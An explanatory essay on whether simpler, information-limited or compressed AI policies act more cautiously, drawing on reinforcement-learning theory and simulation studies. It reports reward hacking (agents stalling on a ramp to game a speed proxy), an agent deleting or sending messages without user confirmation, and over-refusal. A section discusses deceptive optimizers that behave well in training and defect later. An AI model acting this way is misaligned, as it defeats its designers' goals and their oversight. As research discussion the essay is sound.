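# Whether simpler or compressed policies behave more conservatively, and why

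## Meanings of simplicity and of conservative behaviour

In artificial intelligence, a policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions from what it observes. The agent may be a program that drives a car, the controller of a walking robot, or a language model that operates other software. Its policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Engineers like simple policies because they run on cheap chips, respond quickly and use little power. Some researchers also expect them to be more cautious. In *Robust Predictable Control*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) argued that an agent which can take in only a little information at each moment will avoid risky manoeuvres, because they require close attention.

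Suppose an engineer replaces the network that drives a car with a much smaller one, and the car begins to drive more slowly. The car may be safer, because the small network may have learned a style it can manage, with long gaps and no overtaking. Or the network may be underfitting, which means it has not learned the behaviour that its training rewards, because the model or the training is too limited. In that case the car is slow because the network never learned to drive fast, and it may be just as bad at braking. The two cases look the same on an empty road, so anyone who wants to rely on the slowness has to find out which one applies. This is harder because researchers use both "simple" and "conservative" to mean several different things.

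### Training and shrinking a policy

Most of the policies in question come from reinforcement learning. The agent acts and receives a number, the reward, after each step, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions which led to high reward become more likely. In symbols, the policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

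$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\gamma$, a number between zero and one, makes later rewards count for less. The reward is nearly always a proxy reward: something that designers can measure, such as average traffic speed, in place of what they want, such as short journeys for everyone.

Capacity is how complicated a policy a given network can represent, and it is often estimated by counting parameters. An engineer who wants a simple policy can impose a hard restriction by choosing a low-capacity network, or can keep a large network and add a soft preference for simplicity through regularization, which penalises complicated solutions in the training objective. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, illustrates the difference with curve fitting. A second-order polynomial can represent nothing more complicated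 than a parabola. A fifteenth-order polynomial can represent almost any curve, but if the penalty on each coefficient grows with its order, the fitted curve uses the higher-order terms only where they are needed to fit the data. In Wilson's comparison, the penalised fifteenth-order polynomial matched or beat the second-order one at every dataset size.

Other methods start from an existing model. Distillation trains a student model, usually a smaller one, to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model. A teacher in a simulator may have privileged information, such as the exact friction of the floor, that the student won't have when it is used. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. For example, seven billion weights take 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Pruning deletes weights or whole parts of the network.

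### Senses of "simple"

Parameter count is the easiest measure of simplicity to obtain and probably the least informative. Wilson calls it "a poor proxy for model complexity" and reports that, after training and compression, networks with more parameters can take less memory to store than networks with fewer. A large network may therefore implement a simple policy.

A policy can also be simple in the sense that a short program can produce it. The length of the shortest such program is the policy's Kolmogorov complexity. No algorithm can compute this length in general, but the size of a compressed file sets an upper limit on it. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines a version for agents called policy description length, which is the fewest bits that encode the policy in a chosen coding scheme. A policy with a short description is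 not necessarily cautious. For example, a driving policy that always accelerates has a very short description.

The information rate measures something else, namely how many bits per step the actions carry about the observations. Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, define the complexity of a policy this way, as the mutual information between states and actions:

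$$I(A;S) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s) - \log p(a)\right].$$

Here $p(a)$ is how often the agent takes action $a$ overall. A car that turns left at every fork has a rate of zero, while one that follows the signs, and so turns left at half the forks and right at the others, has a rate of one bit per fork. As the rate falls towards zero, the policy falls back on its default action, which is what it does when it uses little or none of what it observes. In Wu and Sims's algorithm, $p(a)$ starts out uniform and then follows a moving average of the agent's past actions. The default is therefore a habit, and is no safer than the conditions in which the agent formed it. A car that formed its habit on an open motorway would keep going by default.

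Eysenbach and colleagues count bits over whole sequences of observations. Their agent predicts its next internal summary of the world, and only the part it fails to predict adds to the count. A long and intricate movement can therefore require few bits if it is predictable. They use lane keeping to illustrate how little information a controller may need: a camera delivers millions of bits, but only a few, about the car's position in the lane, matter for steering.

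*Complexity-Regularized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a different probability-based measure, borrowed from physics, that assigns zero complexity to both fully random and fully deterministic policies. A driver that reads every sign and always obeys it would therefore count as simple by this measure, even though its information rate is high.

Low sensitivity means that a small change in what the agent observes produces only a small change in what it does. The Lipschitz constant measures sensitivity as the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. A policy can have a low information rate and still be highly sensitive. For example, a thermostat that switches the heating fully on or fully off carries at most one bit per step, yet at its threshold a temperature change of a hundredth of a degree changes the action.

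Small weights keep a network's sensitivity low. In *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025) use the size of the weights as a complexity measure for controllers. They point out that the product of the norms (roughly, the maximum amplification) of a network's linear layers is an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant, and therefore on its sensitivity. A network with large weights may still respond gently, because the effects of different weights can cancel.

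Finally, a policy can be simple relative to a reference policy, in that it takes little information to say how the two differ. The usual yardstick is KL divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}.$$

If the reference policy brakes half the time in some state and the new policy always brakes there, the divergence in that state is one bit. The reference may be an enormous network, and then a policy close to it is simple only in the sense that it diverges little from the reference.

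### Senses of "conservative"

The behaviours that researchers call cautious or conservative vary just as much. A policy can show any one of them and still be dangerous.

| Sense | What it picks out | An unsafe policy that still fits |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Each action resembles the last, and similar situations get similar actions | Rolling at a steady speed into a parked lorry |
| Small | Little force, speed or movement per action | Typing one short command that erases a folder |
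| Hazard-avoiding | Wide margins from whatever would damage the agent | Swerving round a pothole into a cyclist |
| Low in side effects | Little change to the world beyond the task | Walking past a kitchen fire that is no part of the task |
| Close to a trusted policy | Choices near those of a known controller or model | Copying that controller's habit of tailgating |
| Declining to act | Refusing, stopping or waiting | Standing still on a railway crossing |

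Some of these senses of "conservative" overlap with senses of "simple". *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) defines smooth control partly as taking similar actions in similar states, which is the same as low sensitivity. Closeness to a reference policy is also used as a meaning of both words. Where the two meanings coincide, the claim that simple policies are conservative is true by definition. The claim is empirical only when the meanings are distinct, as in the claim that networks with few parameters keep wider margins from hazards.

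Safe behaviour need not be smooth or small, as emergency braking shows. UN Regulation No. 152, reproduced in the Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 98/01* (2021), requires an automatic system that detects an imminent collision to demand braking of at least 5.0 m/s². At that rate, a car travelling at 60 km/h needs about 28 metres to stop. The American rule for cars built from September 2029, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations), requires a car to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle from any speed between 10 and 80 km/h without the driver braking. To limit false alarms, it also requires the system to add less than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) to the peak braking when the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks. A controller that braked equally for both obstacles would either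 hit the stopped vehicle or brake too hard on the plate. To pass both tests, it has to tell the obstacles apart and respond to them very differently, which takes information and some sensitivity to the input.

A policy can cause harm by keeping still. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained networks of various sizes to control a car joining a motorway in a traffic simulator. The designers wanted short commutes, but the proxy reward was the average speed of all the cars. The smaller networks merged and slowed the other traffic slightly, while the larger ones stopped the car on the ramp permanently, which kept the motorway fast. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes the same behaviour, in which the stationary car blocks those behind it and their commute times grow without limit. The policy of stopping is smooth, makes small movements and hits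 nothing, but it has the worst side effects of any policy in the comparison.

In another simulation by Pan and colleagues, the agent set social-distancing rules during an epidemic. The larger network tightened the rules earlier than the smaller one, which reduced both intensive care use and the average severity of the rules. Whether this counts as conservative depends on what the word means. The larger network kept further from the medical hazard, but it did so by intervening before the public could see much reason for it, causing political damage that was not included in its reward.

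For language models that operate software, the size of an action barely predicts its consequences. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, sort software tools into those that only compute, those that read data, those that make changes someone can later correct, and those whose effects nobody can undo. Sending an email is in the last group because the recipients have read it. On one set of office tasks, their base model deleted things or sent messages 94 times without the user's confirmation, each time with a single short call.

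Declining to act can be a by-product of the training data. Kovalenko and Redchych found that stock refusals in widely used public datasets taught a small model not to use tools at all. Its score on one part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public test of tool use, fell from 88.0 to 31.4, then recovered to 84.8 after they filtered out the refusals. Such a model has mostly lost the ability to do its job, even though it looks restrained. Similarly, compressed chat models that refuse more often may be over-refusing, which means declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

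### Limits during training and compression after training

The timing of the restriction matters a great deal, because an agent that learns under a limit can change its plans to suit it. Eysenbach and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward for each bit their simulated driver used while it was learning. The driver used more bits per observation whenever another car came within 15 metres, so the heavily compressed version learned to stay more than 30 metres back, where it could mostly avoid the penalty.

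Compression after training offers no such opportunity. If a trained driving policy tailgates, rounding its weights to 4 bits will most likely leave it still tailgating and responding less exactly to the car in front. If it becomes more cautious, that is due to rounding errors, and there is no particular reason to expect those to make it safer. Evidence about agents that learned with few bits therefore does not carry over to models quantized after training.

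Distillation falls between the two. The student learns under its own limited capacity, but its objective is usually to match the teacher, so it gains nothing by choosing an easier route that the teacher would not take. Engineers can also train a model further after quantization or pruning, which gives it some chance to adapt.

Experiments should also separate the effect of the kind of restriction from the effect of network size. Mysore and colleagues compared networks of the same architecture with and without a penalty on abrupt actions in a small tracking task, so any difference in smoothness came from the penalty. They distinguish their method from earlier work that penalised the weights and measured only reward scores.

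### Four tests of a dependable safety property

Caution that a designer can rely on should survive a change of circumstances. Four questions separate it from a side effect of poor learning.

1. **Does the caution persist when competence is matched?** In both of the navigation tasks that Wu and Sims used, simpler policies earned less. They also lost less when the hazards moved, but a policy that starts lower has less to lose. Eysenbach and colleagues likewise name lower reward on the training task as the main limitation of policies that use few bits. A fair comparison sets the simple policy beside a complicated one that performs equally well, perhaps a copy saved earlier in training. For a race car this means comparing crashes at the same speed.

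2. **Does it persist in rare dangerous situations?** A 30-metre gap in ordinary simulated traffic does not reveal what the driver does when a lorry sheds its load. Such moments barely affect an average score, and many are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in training. A policy that falls back on its default action there is only as safe as the default.

3. **Does it persist when the safe response is large or fast?** Mysore and colleagues report that their smoother agents took longer to reach the goal in two standard tasks, balancing a pendulum and landing a spacecraft. The delay cost a little reward in those simulations. In front of a stopped car it could cause a collision.

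4. **Does it persist when the reward or the amount of training changes?** When Pan and colleagues rewarded agents in the aeroplane game Riverraid for surviving while shooting as little as possible, the larger networks typically shot less and lived longer, so there the more capable agents were the restrained ones. With a different reward in the same game, one that put too little weight on smooth flying, longer training first improved the behaviour that the designers wanted and then made it worse. A network tested at only one point in its training, under only one reward, could have looked either careful or reckless.

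## What theory predicts when a policy gets fewer bits

A policy whose actions carry little information about the surroundings has to act in much the same way everywhere. If an agent makes one decision at a time and has no influence over which situation it meets next, we can derive its behavior exactly in a few lines of algebra, and the result is not always cautious. The case for expecting caution is stronger for agents that act over many steps, because they can steer towards situations where a crude response is good enough.

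### A price on information

In state $s$, which occurs with probability $P(s)$, the agent takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s)$. It maximises its expected reward minus a price on the information that its actions carry about the states:

$$\mathbb{E}[r(s,a)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\, I(A;S).$$

Here $I(A;S)$ is the information rate and $1/\beta$ is the penalty per unit of information, so a smaller $\beta$ means a larger penalty. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

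To solve the problem, hold the overall action frequencies $p(a)$ fixed for a moment. In each state the agent then wants the largest possible value of

$$F(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, r(s,a) - \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{p(a)}.$$

Now define a candidate policy,

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{p(a)\, e^{\beta r(s,a)}}{Z(s)}, \qquad Z(s) = \sum_{a} p(a)\, e^{\beta r(s,a)}.$$

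Solving this definition for $r(s,a)$ and substituting the result into $F(s)$ gives

$$F(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log Z(s) - \frac{1}{\beta}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. The agent starts from its habits, $p(a)$, and multiplies the probability of each action by a factor that grows with the reward for that action in the current state. The habits must also equal the policy's average over states, $p(a) = \sum_s P(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)$. A standard method alternates between updating the policy and updating the habits until both stop changing.

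Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, derived the same exponential formula from assumptions about effort. They assumed that the effort of settling on an outcome depends only on its probability, that effort adds up when the agent settles in stages, and that less probable outcomes take more effort. Only a multiple of $-\log p$ meets all three conditions. They also showed that $\beta$ behaves like an amount of search. If the agent draws options at random from its default and keeps the best one, a larger $\beta$ corresponds to more draws. In their example, an agent looks for the largest of ten numbers with a penalty of 0.02 per draw, and its best policy is to stop after about 35 draws.

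Ortega and Braun take the default as given, however, whereas in the derivation above the agent also chooses $p(a)$. The difference matters most when the information runs out. At zero bits the policy is the same in every state, $\pi(a \mid s) = p(a)$, and the expected reward becomes

$$\sum_a p(a)\,\bar r(a), \qquad \bar r(a) = \sum_s P(s)\, r(s,a).$$

An agent that can choose $p(a)$ does best by putting all the probability on the action with the highest average reward. An agent whose default is fixed in advance ends up following it, however bad it is.

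### The braking example

Suppose a road is clear 90% of the time and blocked 10% of the time. Going earns 1 when the road is clear and costs $c$ when it is blocked, and braking earns 0 either way. A car that always goes earns $0.9 - 0.1c$ on average, and a car that always brakes earns 0. With no information, then, the best policy is to brake always if $c$ exceeds 9 and to go always if $c$ is below 9. Perfect behaviour means going exactly when the road is clear. Its actions reveal the state completely, which takes

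$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47$$

bits per decision.

So the same shortage of information can produce a car that never moves or a car that hits every obstruction, depending on the penalty the designer chose. The outcome also depends on how often the road is blocked. If the road is blocked with probability $q$, the uninformed car switches from driving to stopping when the penalty $c$ exceeds $(1-q)/q$. For an obstruction that appears once in a thousand decisions, the penalty has to exceed 999 before the car brakes. Rare hazards therefore hardly affect the default action unless the reward function penalizes them very heavily.

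This dependence remains with partial information. The table below sets $\beta = 0.2$, which penalises each bit by about 3.5 units of reward. It compares the agent's optimised default with a uniform default, which gives going and braking equal weight.

| Crash cost and default | Goes when blocked, with no information | Goes when blocked, at 3.5 per bit | Goes when clear, at 3.5 per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
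| $c = 5$, optimised | 100% | 93% | 98% |
| $c = 5$, uniform | 50% | 27% | 55% |
| $c = 20$, optimised | 0% | 1.6% | 52% |
| $c = 20$, uniform | 50% | 1.8% | 55% |

With a crash penalty of 5, the car with the optimised default nearly always goes, uses almost no information, and drives into 93% of the obstructions. This is optimal under its objective, because the penalty for the information needed to prevent most of those crashes is larger than the penalty for the crashes themselves. With a crash penalty of 20 and the same information penalty, the car is timid and stops at nearly half of the clear roads.

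Soft actor-critic, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, implicitly assumes a uniform default, and a variant called MIRACLE learns its default from the actions the agent takes (Saanum, Éltető and colleagues, 2023, *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*). Both kinds are in use, so predicting what a simplified policy will do requires first knowing which default the training method uses.

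The formula doesn't make the agent risk-averse, either. Ortega and Braun's framework has a separate parameter for that. Each decision has a value of $\beta$ that measures how well the agent can optimise it, and each chance event has its own $\beta$ that measures how far the agent's beliefs lean towards good or bad outcomes. An agent that leans towards bad outcomes is risk-averse, and one that leans all the way plans for the worst case. In their classification, both kinds of agent have unlimited resources for choosing actions. An agent can therefore be risk-averse without being short of information, and vice versa.

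### Networks far from their training data

A policy can also lose its information by accident, when it meets inputs unlike those it learned from. Many researchers expected neural networks to respond erratically in such cases. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that the outputs often drift towards a constant instead. The constant is usually close to the best output the network could give without seeing the input at all,

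$$f^* = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i),$$

where $y_i$ are the correct answers in the training data and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, the error that training reduces. They measured how unfamiliar a set of inputs was by how easily a simple classifier could tell it apart from the training data. The more unfamiliar the inputs, the closer the outputs came to $f^*$, across eight datasets of images and text, three loss functions and two families of network.

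Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds constants called biases. Kang and colleagues argue that training aligns the weights with the few directions that familiar inputs use. An unfamiliar input mostly misses those directions, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases dominate the output. The accumulated biases are close to $f^*$, so the output is too. The team measured both the shrinking signal and the closeness of the biases to $f^*$ in trained networks, and proved related results for a simplified class of deep networks.

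This is the zero-bit case again, and whether the constant output is cautious depends on what the designer trained the network to output. In the braking example with a crash penalty of 20, a network that learns to predict each action's reward has a constant output of $0.9 - 2 = -1.1$ for going and 0 for braking, so in a strange scene it would tend to brake. A network that learns to name the right action for each road has a constant output of 90% go and 10% brake, so in the same scene it would tend to go, even though the two networks could drive identically on familiar roads.

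Kang and colleagues tested the same contrast with image classifiers that could decline to answer. The reward was 1 for a right answer, -4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. With ten classes, always naming the same class gives an average reward of $0.1 \times 1 - 0.9 \times 4 = -3.5$, so the best constant action is to decline. As they added noise to the images, a network that predicted rewards declined more often. A standard classifier, which learned only which class was correct, almost never declined. On ordinary images, the two received similar rewards.

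The drift has exceptions. Images altered to fool a classifier pushed its outputs further from the constant. A network that estimated people's ages reverted to the constant when the photographs were blurred, but gave higher and higher ages when they contained speckled noise, possibly because the rough texture resembled wrinkles. These tests involved single predictions, and Kang and colleagues left agents that act over many steps to later work. In 2024 Kang and other colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. On unfamiliar questions, a fine-tuned model tended to give the kind of answer that its fine-tuning data had paired with unfamiliar examples. If that answer was "I don't know", the model tended to give it too.

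### Choosing situations that need less precision

Unlike the one-step driver, an agent that acts over many steps can avoid situations where imprecision has bad consequences. In the standard example, cliff-walking, an agent has to cross a grid from one corner to the other, and the shortest path runs along the edge of a cliff. This path is best for an agent that moves perfectly.

Suppose instead that the agent moves in a random direction on one step in ten. Each step along the edge then carries a one-in-forty chance of falling, or about 22% over ten steps. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates the value of each path as if the agent will always choose the best move from then on. It therefore learns to walk along the edge and keeps falling off while it explores. Sarsa, another standard algorithm, estimates the value of the agent's actual behaviour, including the random moves, so it learns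 to keep away from the edge. *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited* (2018) gives this allowance for exploration as the main reason Sarsa does better than Q-learning during training.

Penalizing the use of information has a similar effect. Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, introduced G-learning, which adds a penalty to each action for departing from a uniform default. In their grid, each step carried a penalty of 1 and a fall carried a penalty of 5. The G-learning agent kept away from the cliff even better than Expected Sarsa, a refinement of Sarsa. Their explanation is that an agent near the edge needs information to rule out the downward move, whereas in open ground it can wander without much harm.

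The size of the effect follows from the many-step version of the formula. For moves with a certain outcome, Ortega and Braun's recursion gives the value of a state as

$$V(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_a p(a)\, e^{\beta\,[r(s,a) + V(s')]},$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows. When information is expensive, this is close to the average result of acting by default, so a state is valuable if the default does well there. Take a square where three of the four possible moves cost nothing extra and the fourth costs 5. With a uniform default and $\beta = 0.25$, standing on that square costs about 0.79. A detour one row inland adds two steps, at a cost of 2, so as a rough estimate it pays once the edge is three squares long or more. With $\beta = 5$ the square costs only 0.06, and the detour pays only if the edge is about 35 squares long.

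The caution therefore depends on how heavily the method penalizes information. Fox and colleagues raised $\beta$ steadily during learning because they wanted the agent to end up with the best path. On the cliff they raised it so slowly that it reached only 0.25 after the 250,000 steps they report. As $\beta$ keeps rising, the method turns into Q-learning, and the preferred path moves back to the edge.

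The agent's caution also depends on the default policy being dangerous near the hazard. At the edge of the cliff, a uniform default steps off a quarter of the time, so the agent has a reason to stay away. If the agent instead learned its default from its own behaviour, and mostly moved right, then moving right would need little information anywhere, including along the edge. Habit can make a dangerous route easy to follow, much as a driver can follow a familiar mountain road with little attention.

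### The theory of Robust Predictable Control

Eysenbach and colleagues built their method, robust predictable control, on a default that changes from moment to moment. An encoder $\phi$ turns the state $s_t$ into an internal summary $z_t$, and a second network, $m$, predicts the next summary from the current summary and action. The agent learns with an altered reward,

$$\tilde r = r(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\left[\log m(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t) - \log \phi(z_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1})\right],$$

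in which $\lambda$ is the price of information and the bracket is minus the information that the agent failed to predict. Training adjusts $\lambda$ until the discounted total of information stays within a budget $C$.

The best encoder has the same form as the one-step solution. It multiplies the prediction $m$ by the exponential of the expected future reward, so the prediction is the default. With no information, the agent would continue from its own predictions, like a driver finishing a planned turn with closed eyes. Because the altered reward also penalizes future information use, the agent learns to avoid states where its predictions fail, which is why the simulated driver learned to keep a long following distance.

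The agent avoids unpredictability, which only partly overlaps with danger. Traffic at close range is both unpredictable and dangerous, but a steady drift towards a wall is dangerous and easy to predict. The agent also remains unfamiliar with the hazards it avoids because they are hard to predict, and Eysenbach and colleagues note that the states hardest to compress may be the most informative ones to explore.

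Predictable movements need not be small or smooth. In a simulated walking task, Eysenbach and colleagues' agent needed many more bits whenever a foot touched the ground, so the compressed policy took fewer, bigger steps. Saanum and colleagues trained walkers to produce predictable sequences of actions. One of their agents held some joints at a constant setting and switched others between two extreme values, because a signal with only two values is easy to predict.

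Eysenbach and colleagues prove two bounds that might seem to support a safety claim. One of them, Lemma 5.2, compares a policy that sees its surroundings with a blind version that runs on predictions alone:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{blind}}[R] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{seeing}}[R] - R_{\max}\sqrt{C/2}.$$

Here $R$ is the return and $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible return. The information budget limits the KL divergence between the sequences of events that the two versions produce. By Pinsker's inequality, this also limits the difference between their average returns.

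The bound is uninformative unless $C$ is below 2, because otherwise it allows the blind version to lose the entire return. Eysenbach and colleagues calculate that, with a discount factor of 0.99, keeping $C$ below 2 requires the policy to use less than 0.02 units of information per step. Their compressed driver had a limit of 0.1 per observation. At the same discount factor, that limit gives $C = 10$, and the bound permits a loss of 2.2 times the highest possible return.

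A tighter bound would still not measure safety. In the braking example, the car that always goes hits every obstruction, yet it satisfies the bound perfectly because it uses no information and so behaves the same whether or not it can see.

Lemma 5.3 concerns generalization. It treats a task with chance events as a mixture of many fixed versions, each specified by a random string of $b$ bits, and limits how often the return on one version differs from the average by more than $\epsilon$:

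$$P\left[\,|R(\hat M) - R(M)| > \epsilon\,\right] \;\leq\; \frac{C+1}{2b\epsilon^2 - 1}.$$

Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, $b$ is 1,000 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. The chance of such a difference is then at most 11% for a policy with $C = 1$ and at most 58% for one with $C = 10$. This is a reason to expect policies with few bits to overfit less. But the lemma assumes that the new versions come from the same distribution as those in training, so it does not cover a hazard that training never included. It also limits differences in either direction, so a policy that does equally badly everywhere satisfies it easily. Neither lemma accounts for hazards, force or side effects, except as far as they affect the reward.

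### Unstable systems need a minimum of information

In the braking example, fewer bits meant less reward, but a car with an optimised default never earned less than the best constant action would. In some tasks, though, no constant action is acceptable. For example, a two-legged robot will fall unless it keeps correcting its balance.

Suppose the robot's tilt $x$ doubles at every step unless the controller corrects it, so that $x' = 2x + u$, where $u$ is the correction. If the controller knows only that $x$ lies somewhere in an interval of width $w$, then one step later the interval has width $2w$. The correction shifts the interval but doesn't narrow it, which takes new information. With $R$ bits, the controller can tell which of $2^R$ equal parts of the interval contains the tilt, which leaves a width of $2w/2^R$. The uncertainty stays bounded only if $R$ is at least 1. For a system that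 multiplies deviations by $a$ at each step, the minimum is $\log_2|a|$ bits per step. If the system is unstable in several directions, the minimums for those directions add up.

In 2004 Nair and Evans, and separately Tatikonda and Mitter, proved general versions of this result, the data-rate theorem. It applies to any controller, however much it remembers or computes, as long as the starting point is uncertain or there are disturbances along the way. The minimum can be small in practice. If a deviation doubles every second and the controller acts fifty times a second, each step needs only 0.02 bits. Below the minimum, the error grows without limit whatever default is chosen.

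An agent that learns under a tight information limit may avoid the problem by choosing a stable posture. A robot that sits down, for example, needs no information to stay seated. This is cautious, but it is a failure if the task was to walk. A rocket in flight has no stable posture to choose, and a finished controller can't choose one if its feedback is coarsened later. If that feedback falls below the minimum needed to keep the robot upright, the robot tips over.

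Limits on the size of actions can cause the same failure when information is perfect. Suppose the controller measures the tilt exactly and pushes back in proportion to it, with strength $k$:

$$x' = 2x - kx = (2-k)\,x.$$

The tilt shrinks only if $2-k$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, so $k$ must lie between 1 and 3. At $k = 1.2$ the tilt shrinks by a fifth at each step. At $k = 0.8$ it grows by a fifth at each step, and since $1.2^{20} \approx 38$, it is about 38 times as large after 20 steps. A penalty on strong actions that lowered $k$ from 1.2 to 0.8 would make the controller gentler, but the robot would fall. Too much force also fails. At $k = 3.2$ the tilt grows as fast as at $k = 0.8$ while swinging from side to side.

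### Whether the smallest circuit could contain an optimizer

Some AI safety researchers worry that training could produce an optimizer, a program that searches for ways to reach a goal, and that its goal could differ from the designers'. Such a program might behave well during training because good behaviour keeps it in use, then stop later. If pursuing a hidden goal requires a larger policy, a strong enough preference for small policies might also rule out such programs.

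Paul Christiano (2018), in *Open question*, asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit (a network of logic gates) that solves a task could contain an optimizer with other aims, which he called a daemon. His intuition was that it could not. If the daemon reasons about whether to predict well and always concludes yes during training, a smaller circuit could leave out that reasoning and start from the answer. The smaller circuit would also have no way to reach a different answer later.

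Christiano did not have a proof and described two obstacles to finding one. First, the terms "daemon" and "optimization" have no precise definitions. Second, the parts of a daemon may be so entangled, in the extreme case by encryption, that no efficient procedure could find the smaller circuit inside the original circuit. A proof would have to show that the smaller circuit exists without showing how to build it.

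A 2019 counterargument holds that even the smallest circuit for a task might run a policy with a hidden aim. For a large collection of tasks such as "classify this image, given these labelled examples", the smallest circuit that handles all of them might be one that learns: it searches for a policy that fits the examples and then runs that policy. Suppose that on one task the search finds a policy with a hidden aim. The whole collection can be combined into a single task by giving the circuit a problem chosen at random. The average score on the combined task equals the average score over the collection, so the same circuit is still the smallest one that reaches the required score, and it runs a policy with a hidden aim on at least one input. This is possible because making the circuit as small as possible doesn't make it search for small policies.

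Most of the replies concern the premise that the smallest circuit would learn at all. A circuit could instead store the right policy for each task, without any search. The answer is that the store grows with the number of tasks while a learning procedure stays the same size, so with enough tasks the learning circuit is smaller. For example, a circuit that has to find the minimum of any bowl-shaped function it receives would probably do better with a general method than with a list of answers. Another reply is that the proof uses no property of deception, so any other property could take its place in the proof. The conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that the search produces a deceptive policy on some task.

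Another counterexample is more direct and needs no learning. Suppose the task is to predict what a person will say after thinking for $n$ steps, where $n$ varies up to some maximum. The natural circuit simulates every step and uses a switch to read off the answer at step $n$. A smaller circuit leaves out the switch, which enforced the limit on thinking time, and always reads the final step. If the simulated person deliberately ignores the extra time on every question that might be part of training, the smaller circuit passes all the tests. On other questions, the person can use the extra time as they like.

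How far this applies to neural networks depends on which kind of simplicity training favours. Carlsmith, writing about AI systems that might only pretend to share their designers' aims, calls discussions of simplicity "often problematically vague" and notes that the researcher Evan Hubinger uses the word to mean the length of the code needed to write down an algorithm. A short program can run for a very long time, so it may correspond to an enormous circuit. Christiano thought daemons were a real problem for methods that prefer short programs and ignore running time, and he suspected a preference for efficient computation would avoid them. He added that nearly all realistic training methods favour short descriptions to a large degree, for example by reusing the same weights in many places. Ordinary training also fixes the size of the network in advance and favours small weights within it,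 so it does not select for the smallest circuit.

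## Simulated agents given fewer bits or smaller networks

Researchers have tested the link between simplicity and caution in simulators in two ways. Some penalize the agent for using information while keeping its network the same size, and others vary the network's size without that penalty. The more restricted agents often behave more tamely under both methods, but the two kinds of experiment used very different rewards. The low-information driving agents lost reward when they crashed, while most of the evidence about small networks comes from rewards that the experimenters deliberately misspecified.

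### Driving on fewer bits

Eysenbach and colleagues used networks of the same size at every information limit, with two layers of 256 units for each part of the policy. The limit applied only to the policy, not to the critic, a second network that estimates future reward during training. Any change in the policy's behaviour therefore came from the limit and not from a smaller network.

The first driving task used a two-way road in a public simulator. The agent earned reward for driving as fast as possible and could overtake by moving into the oncoming lane. The fewer bits an agent could use, the fewer cars it passed, as the theory predicts.

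With the simulator's original reward, the agent often hit other cars, so Eysenbach and colleagues added a penalty of 50 for each crash. This penalty may explain the low-bit drivers' caution as much as the bit limit does. In the braking example above, an agent short of information stops if the crash penalty is large and drives into obstructions if it is small. Separating the two effects would require an experiment that varies both the penalty and the bit limit.

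Another version of the task kept the car in its own lane and used the reward $(x/2000)^{10}$, where $x$ is the distance travelled. Driving 10% further multiplies this reward by about 2.6, so the driver had a strong incentive to follow closely. The driver limited to 0.1 bits per observation still kept the gap of more than 30 metres described earlier.

Neither task compared drivers at the same speed. A car that doesn't overtake spends more time behind slow traffic, and slower cars usually have more time to react. The published results include the number of cars passed and the following distances, but not crash rates at equal speeds. A useful control would be an unrestricted driver with a lower speed limit, set so that both cars cover the same distance in the same time. If the low-bit driver still crashed less, its caution would have a safety benefit beyond that of driving slowly.

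### Return and robustness at low bit rates

On simulated robots, Eysenbach and colleagues mostly measured return. On Walker, a two-legged robot rewarded for moving forward, their method earned 3,562 at 0.3 bits per observation. Under the same limit, a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, earned 1,978, and two methods that compress each observation separately earned about 530. All four policies were compressed, so these figures show the benefit of predicting the next observation, but not that compression leaves return unchanged. Eysenbach and colleagues think the loss of reward from using few bits is probably unavoidable.

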